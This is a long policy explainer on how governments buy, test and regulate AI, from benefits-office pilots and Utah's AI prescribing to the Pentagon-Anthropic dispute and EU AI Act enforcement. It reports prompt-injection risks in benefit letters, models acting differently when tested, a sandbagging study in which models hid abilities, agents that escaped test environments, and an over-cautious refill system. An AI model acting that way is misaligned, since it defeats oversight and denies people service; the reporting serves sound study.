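Access to a good model improves a public service only when officials use it well. Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit receives 10,000 letters a month from people whose rent, income or household has changed. A caseworker reads each letter, looks up the file, decides whether to change the payment and writes a reply. The agency wants a model to draft the decision and the reply for the caseworker to check.

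This is a sensible first task because it is common, experienced staff can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a person checks the draft before any payment goes out. Deciding whether a family has lied about its income would be a bad first task. Such cases are rarer, people dispute the answers, and a false accusation is hard to undo.

### From the first test to daily use

Before it buys anything, the agency should measure how good its current service is. Senior caseworkers can redo a random sample of old cases, without seeing the original decisions, to show how often staff make mistakes. An agency that skips this step might reject a model that makes mistakes in 5% of cases without knowing that its staff make them in 6%.

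The gain from each letter is roughly

gain = w(t₀ − t₁) − m − L(e₁ − e₀)

where w is the hourly cost of a caseworker, t₀ and t₁ are the hours spent on a letter before and after the change, m is the price of using the model, L is the average cost of a wrong decision, and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates before and after. If a caseworker costs $30 an hour and the time per letter falls from 15 minutes to 6, the agency saves $4.50. Suppose the model costs 5 cents per letter and a wrong decision costs $200, including the harm to the family. A rise of just 2.2 percentage points in the error rate would then cancel the whole gain.

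The agency can first run the model on old cases, then on new letters without using its drafts, and finally give caseworkers the drafts for a randomly chosen half of the letters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 6% to 8%, it needs about 2,500 letters in each half. Those 5,000 letters arrive in two weeks, but rechecking the decisions would take about 1,250 hours. The agency hopes to save 1,500 hours every month, so the test is worth the time.

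The software should let the model read only the file each letter concerns, and should not let it change payments. Otherwise, hidden instructions in a letter could lead the model to approve a claim or reveal someone else's records. The agency should also log each letter, the records the model read, the model version, the draft and the caseworker's changes. If errors rise after the supplier updates the model, the agency can use the log to find the families affected. The log contains personal data, so it needs strict access rules and a deletion date.

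The caseworker signs the decision, but the agency has to make it possible to check the draft properly. If managers expect a caseworker to approve a draft every minute, they share the blame for mistakes. Managers can measure how carefully caseworkers check by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error and stopping it before it goes out. Families should keep their right to appeal to a person.

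Before the agency starts using the model, it should decide what would make it stop, while nobody has a success to defend. It might pause if errors rise above the rate from before the model was introduced, either overall or among people who write in a second language. It can only stop if enough staff still know how to do the work without the model.

### Buying for the whole government

A central purchasing body can negotiate for every agency at once and check a product's security once for all of them, as the General Services Administration does in the United States. In August 2025 it opened USAi, where agencies can try models from several developers for free, and it agreed with Google on a price of 47 cents per agency for Gemini through 2026. The Pentagon's service, GenAI.mil, opened that December and had over a million users within about two months. Neither number is much help to another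 government, because the price is an introductory offer and the user count doesn't show whether people are doing better work.

The British government's AI incubator built Consult, a program that sorts replies to public consultations by theme. In 2025 it sorted about 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which probably cost more than running the model. This is firmer evidence than the time savings that civil servants report in trials of general AI assistants, because Consult produced a definite output that experts could check.

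Singapore wrote its own assistant, Pair, for its roughly 150,000 public officers and runs it on commercial models. Such software is model-neutral if the government can change the model behind it. A small state can afford to write this kind of software, though it could never afford to train the model. The state still needs terms on data and exit in its contract with the model's supplier.

A buyer therefore controls which tasks the model does, which records it reads, who signs the result and when to stop. It doesn't control how the developer trained the model or which requests the model refuses. The supplier also decides which uses to forbid, unless the contract settles that. In 2026 the Pentagon found it hard to change a supplier's position on forbidden uses.

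### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

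The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments and their laws should decide what an army may do, and that a commander can't let a supplier veto an operation. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose human targets on their own, and that surveillance law has not caught up with software that can combine scattered data into a file on every citizen. Allowing "any lawful use" permits a great deal where the law is vague or out of date.

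On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered his department to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as sabotage or spying. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but said the company would serve the department for up to six more months, according to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI: Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. The formal order of 6 March gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

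The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A California judge blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). An appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

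On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, says the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

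The Pentagon had little power as a customer. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day, so the whole contract was worth roughly 26 hours of sales. The government could do more damage by frightening other customers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even so, Anthropic kept its two prohibitions. The Pentagon also couldn't switch Claude off immediately, since it allowed itself six months to replace it.

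A Canadian or Estonian ministry has far less power over an American developer. Before building a service, it should read the supplier's list of forbidden uses and ask the supplier to promise not to add to it during the contract. It should also test whether the model refuses legitimate work. A child-protection office, for example, needs a model that will summarise evidence of abuse.

The judges reasonably worry that a supplier might change a model's design, and a benefits office faces that risk as much as an army does. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A buyer can reduce the risk by requiring a fixed version and testing each replacement. If the two sides still can't agree, the buyer can end the contract. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the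 Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but instead used a law that officials rarely invoke.

### Permission to prescribe

The law reserves some work for licensed people such as doctors, so using AI for it requires a regulator's permission as well as a contract. Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to handle such cases. The office and the profession's regulator can together relax particular state rules for one company and one product. The agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can also end an agreement at any time, and the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

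In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah under such an agreement. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A patient sends facial images and answers structured questions, and the system chooses from a short list of approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, but can't prescribe pills. It must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne, or refer them to a doctor.

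ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes supervision that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state instead describes two physicians checking each early prescription and longer intervals between later reviews. The state also requires at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the system before supervision loosens.

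Under the signed agreement between the company and the state (2026), the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. It must have malpractice insurance or set aside its own money for claims, and every prescription is issued under a physician's licence. The company must report a serious injury within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

However, Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed Food and Drug Administration approval before the pilot started. The Utah office says its agreements don't interfere with the federal agency's powers, but that doesn't answer her question.

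### Which errors would the stages catch?

If the system makes a mistake in a proportion p of cases, the chance that at least one mistake appears among n patients is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that physicians would see at least one mistake in 100 patients is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that they would see none before the system began prescribing alone.

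| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 cases | Chance in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The stages would therefore catch common mistakes but probably miss rare ones. The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every mistake. A physician who notices only half of them has a 39% chance of catching a mistake that occurs in 1% of cases during the first 100. The physician can't detect some mistakes at this point, such as those that cause a bad skin reaction three weeks later or involve a condition that doesn't show in the photographs.

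An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose five of the first 100 patients have very dark skin, and the system chooses the wrong treatment for all five but the right one for everyone else. It still reaches 95% agreement. The state should look at results for each group and recruit extra patients from small groups where necessary.

Weekly samples find new problems slowly. If the service issued 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20, an error in 1% of prescriptions would appear in the sample only once every five or six weeks on average. By then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. This may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but not for a drug that could stop someone's heart. An update to the model could also bring new mistakes, so the company should go back to full review after any substantial change.

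Utah has tightened the staging rules in its earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 renewals in total. Its list had 191 drugs, so physicians might have seen some drugs once or not at all. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group of medicines, and it removed two drugs from the list. Legion Health, which renews mental-health prescriptions, has stricter conditions than Nolla. The Utah office requires over 98% agreement in Legion's first 250 cases and over 99% in the next 1,000.

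Agreement between doctor and machine is only a rough measure of quality. In Doctronic's first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two supported renewal in 97%. Physicians thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it wouldn't renew. The sample was small, and the company's own physicians did the reviewing.

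Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend that pilot in April 2026. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still approving every renewal. That reason was fair for the first stage, but it can't justify the later ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that physicians check only occasionally as such pilots advance.

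Utah's status report about three months into the Doctronic pilot listed no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. To judge the acne service, Utah should compare patients' skin after a few months with the skin of similar patients who saw a doctor or were still waiting for an appointment. A machine that agrees with doctors 96% of the time might do a lot of good for people who would otherwise get no treatment but very little for people who already have a dermatologist.

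### Can middle powers win by deployment?

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that countries like Britain and Canada should focus on using AI rather than building ever larger models. For most tasks in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model near the frontier is good enough if people build it properly into their work. The gains depend on skills and institutions that these countries already have.

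The commentary proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that other allies could join later. The two countries would buy together to get better prices, and would accept each other's tests and standards so that companies had a larger market. They would also fund military projects that are nearly ready for use, try out systems in joint exercises, and exchange technical staff. Joint buying seems the most immediately useful. It could get a smaller country a longer notice period or better support than that country could negotiate alone, though it wouldn't have changed Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons.

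The paper acknowledges that both countries have often struggled to put their advantages to practical use. Poor data is one reason. In 2024, about 28% of the British central government's computer systems were outdated by the government's own definition. If a benefits office keeps rent records in one old system and income records in another, and the two disagree about who lives at an address, a better model will write a more fluent letter, but it will still be based on the wrong information. The office may need to spend more on cleaning up its records than on AI.

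The results also depend on how managers introduce AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared 39,849 patient visits with and without an AI system that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At first they ignored many of the most serious warnings, and the improvement came after Penda had trained them, appointed colleagues to help and tracked how they responded. A ministry that buys the same software without providing this support shouldn't expect the same result.

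The hardest objection is that successful deployment makes a country more dependent. An office that has halved its staff because a model works well could not cope with a long interruption in service. Some of the savings therefore have to go toward a second supplier, regular practice without the main model, and enough experienced staff to take over. In the housing-benefit example, setting aside 500 of the 1,500 hours saved each month for this would still leave the agency better off, provided the error rate doesn't rise.

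Calling deployment a race is also a little misleading, because a country can benefit from AI without getting ahead of others. American and Chinese companies can buy good models too, and they may use them just as well, so Britain and Canada can't count on getting ahead. But if AI helps a patient in Toronto get treated sooner, that patient is better off even if patients in Boston are treated sooner still.

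## What can a government find out about models it did not build?

A benefits office can check a model's drafts against its own files, but a government needs specialist assessors to find out whether the same model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or give voters the wrong registration deadline. These assessors can learn a lot about a model they didn't train, much as engineers can crash-test a car that someone else designed.

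### An assessment step by step

The assessors start by naming a specific harm, such as "a person with little training uses this model to steal a hospital's patient records." This specifies the attacker, the target and what counts as success, whereas "cyber risk" is too vague to test.

They then choose tasks that represent parts of such an attack, like finding a flaw in a program or moving from one machine to another in a copy of a hospital network. The tasks should be unpublished, since developers may have trained their models on published ones. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Governments can also get tasks from outside firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem,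 a test of chemistry risks that the data company Scale developed with the US government's testing centre.

The assessors also need to test both the version of the model the public will use and one with fewer safeguards, because attackers look for ways round safeguards. They should record exactly which versions they tested, because the developer may change the model soon afterwards.

Next they try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, enough time and good instructions, and let it try each task repeatedly. Repeated attempts matter for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, by the same formula used for spotting rare prescribing errors in Utah.

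The result means little without a baseline. If beginners do almost as well with a free open-weight model, withholding the new one prevents little harm. The dispute over Fable 5 in June was partly about this, since Anthropic argued that much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The assessors must also estimate their uncertainty. If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, its score is 30%, but its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the tasks poorly imitate a real attack.

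Finally, they report to someone who can act. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's testing body, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he would seek an agreement among the G-20 countries in 2027. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers and other governments will listen to Burnham, although he can't order an American company to stop training a model.

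### What each kind of access reveals

The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| Access | What assessors can find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The errors, refusals and advice that ordinary users get | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Developer interface | How the model performs in thousands of repeatable tests, with tools the assessors choose | The filters and web search in the public product |
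| Version with fewer safeguards | Dangerous abilities that a determined attacker might unlock | How the developer trained the model, and what else it has built |
| Internal records | Failed tests, past incidents and models not yet released | Anything the company never recorded or chooses to remove |
| Staff placed inside the company | How decisions are made, and whether employees follow the safety rules | Whatever colleagues keep from them |
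| Model weights | How the model works internally, and how it changes with further training | How the company uses the model |

Different kinds of access reveal different things, so an assessor with a model's weights might still want the developer's records. The weights don't show, for example, whether a manager ignored a warning. But a developer can redact its records, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence that METR had considered most informative.

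Government staff placed inside a company can ask about things that nobody wrote down. But they may come to share the company's views, especially if they hope to work there later. A government can reduce this risk by rotating them and having colleagues outside the company check their conclusions.

A government that holds a model's weights can test the model without the developer watching. It also becomes another target for thieves, so it needs secure machines as well as people who can run the model. Theft is not a concern with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Estonia could therefore examine the Chinese model Kimi K3 more deeply than Claude, even though its officials may use Claude more.

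### Three public testing bodies

Britain's institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the developers cooperate voluntarily.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that fits President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

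The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, because the AI Act lets it demand documents and access to a model. It also writes guidance and promotes the use of AI, so only part of its staff and budget is available for testing.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small, with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
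| Budget | About $80 million a year, before new money | $10 million a year | €46.5 million when it started in 2024 |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power to demand it |
| Public work | Studies of cyber ability, persuasion and safeguards | Assessments of Chinese models, until it stopped publishing | Guidance and a code of practice for developers |

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

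Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. The American centre's annual budget would cover a little over two hours of that, and the British institute's about 18 hours. If the institute spent all its new money in a single year, its budget for that year would cover a little over two days.

Testing a model is much cheaper than building one because assessors pay to run it but not to develop it. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task in the British institute's hacking tests. At that rate, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $15,000. Specialists' salaries cost far more than the computing, and a small country may struggle to find specialists at all.

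The American centre has lacked both money and stability. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). ABC News adds that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

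Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself make officials publish their results.

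Secrecy about testing also affects other countries. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A Canadian minister can't judge whether the American tests covered Canada's concerns without knowing what was tested. Canada could ask for the results in confidence, run its own tests or share the work with Britain.

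### Can a model help a beginner make a virus?

Models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests don't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

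The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the best available models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before learning which group they were in.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three of these made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The people who scored the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

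Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person had succeeded with models and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23. The trial found no significant effect, but it couldn't rule out a fairly large one.

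The researchers had expected 40% of the group with models to finish, and 19% of the other group. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the cell task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

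The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded a picture to them.

A government can conclude from the trial that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists in eight weeks. The trial doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026, and it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that might stop a real attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design. A government should still fund some trials of its own. Paying the participants $20 an hour for their roughly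 22,600 hours of work would have cost about $450,000, less than 5% of the American centre's annual budget.

### Do chatbots tell voters how to vote correctly?

In the autumn of 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested what chatbots told people about the midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The firm Dewey Digital collected the answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search services. It used questions from Google's list of popular searches, in the users' exact wording.

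Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated in a sample from October. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

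The services also refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A country that speaks neither language should test the services in its own language, because nobody else might.

The companies' replies appear in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections. Meta, whose chatbot NPR had included in a separate test, gave only a general statement.

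Anthropic's objection would be serious if the website gave much better answers, because most voters use the website. The nonprofit's check largely resolves the objection, though using the public product from the start would have avoided it. Microsoft doesn't dispute the October result, but its reply means that voters may have had a better service in November.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. "Incomplete" is a much broader test than "wrong", so the two figures don't show that the chatbots improved by October.

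The nonprofit counted misleading answers, but nobody knows how many people lost their vote because of them. Some people will have checked with an election office, and others might have found the same outdated page through an ordinary search. The differences between chatbots are still hard to dismiss, since they all got the same questions. An election office could tell people which services do badly, or publish its deadlines in a form that chatbots can find more easily.

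A small state could also run this kind of test. At 5 cents an answer, 150,000 answers would cost $7,500. Checking them takes more work, but an election office already knows the right answers.

### What outside assessors may miss

The British and American testing bodies depend on developers' goodwill. A developer can give them a weaker version of its model, refuse to show its records or withdraw. An assessor who wants to see the next model may also hesitate to criticise the current one. ABC News reports that in September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't said how it will check that they do it.

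Even a developer willing to have its model tested may leave little time for it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week before a planned release. Assessors can run thousands of automated tasks in that time, but a laboratory trial takes months. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Assessors therefore have to run long trials on older models and use quick tests to judge whether a new model is different enough to make the old result misleading.

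Tests before public release also miss models that companies keep for themselves. A developer might give such a model access to its most valuable systems and use it for months to write code and run experiments. The British institute warned Burnham that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Assessors who wait for a public launch could start testing after the most important use has begun. They need to know when a developer starts using a powerful model internally, and they can learn this only from the developer's records or staff.

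A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so one that behaves well in a test might behave worse in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Assessors can make their tests look more like real work, for example by using files from a real office with the private details removed. If they have the weights, they can also try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. The British institute has found that newer models are generally harder to monitor.

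Results go out of date quickly, too. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A government relying on the older figure would expect criminals to get a dangerous ability later than they actually would. Every assessment should therefore state the model version, the date, and what would make a new test necessary, such as a large jump in scores on a few quick tasks.

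### Do assessors need to train models?

An assessor who has only used finished models may not know how to get the best performance from them. Someone who has trained models is more likely to notice that a poor score comes from a badly chosen setting, or that a developer's records leave out an experiment the developer should have run. But no public testing body could afford to train a frontier model every few months, and one that did would be competing with the companies it assesses.

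Assessors can get much of the same experience by changing existing models, without building one from the start. For a study in *Science*, the British institute's researchers trained some models to be more persuasive and tested them on thousands of people. The most persuasive models tended to make more false claims.

They can also test their own methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025, researchers from the institute and its partners trained some models to hide their abilities and asked colleagues to identify which ones, but the colleagues couldn't do so reliably. Ordinary questioning failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, while a little further training often brought out the hidden ability. Such training requires access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to do it for the assessors.

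A testing body therefore needs some people who train models regularly, and enough chips for them to practise on open-weight models. Britain can use its public supercomputer in Bristol for this. A smaller country could send two or three people to work at the British institute for a year, then have them teach their colleagues when they return.

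## What can a government require of developers?

The British and American testing bodies can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but they can't make the developer fix it. A government that wants more can make a request, write conditions into a purchase contract, pass a binding rule or issue an emergency order.

A government's request works only while the developer wants to cooperate. The developer may do so to please a customer or prevent a new law, but the government cannot penalize it for refusing, or for agreeing and later stopping.

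A government can enforce a purchase condition as a contract. If the developer breaks it, the government can withhold payment, sue or stop buying. Its position is stronger if it has other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that in May 2026 the US defence department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. The department can therefore more easily do without a company that rejects its terms. But a purchase condition covers only what the government buys, not the chatbot that citizens use at home.

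A binding rule protects every customer in the country. A regulator can enforce it with fines or a ban on sales, but this is hard to do against a company that has no staff, property or significant income there. An emergency order relies on an existing law and takes effect before officials have finished investigating, as the American export order of June 2026 did. A court can cancel such an order, but often only after customers have lost the service.

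### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act is the main example of binding rules on developers. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

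All these developers must keep technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt from some of these requirements.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations in total, a tenth of California's threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

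It may need to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with training compute below the threshold. A compute threshold is easy to check in advance, but it can miss a developer that quickly catches up with the leaders using less compute.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties also apply to open-weight models. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, or by other adequate means.

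### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* allows the Office to ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the assessors run.

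If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can face a fine. A company can also face a fine for withholding information or giving misleading answers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

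The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $390 million. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third, so a fine imposed in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or about 16% of that revenue.

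A rich developer might treat such a fine as a business expense, so the power to stop sales is the greater threat. In urgent cases the Commission can use this power before formal proceedings begin, if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. But a recall would have little effect on an open-weight model.

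### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI concern AI agents that got out of test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Anthropic's Claude gained access to three other organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The first requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor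 the use of their models.

Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would not mean it had found either company guilty. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer.

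The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company starts selling something. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

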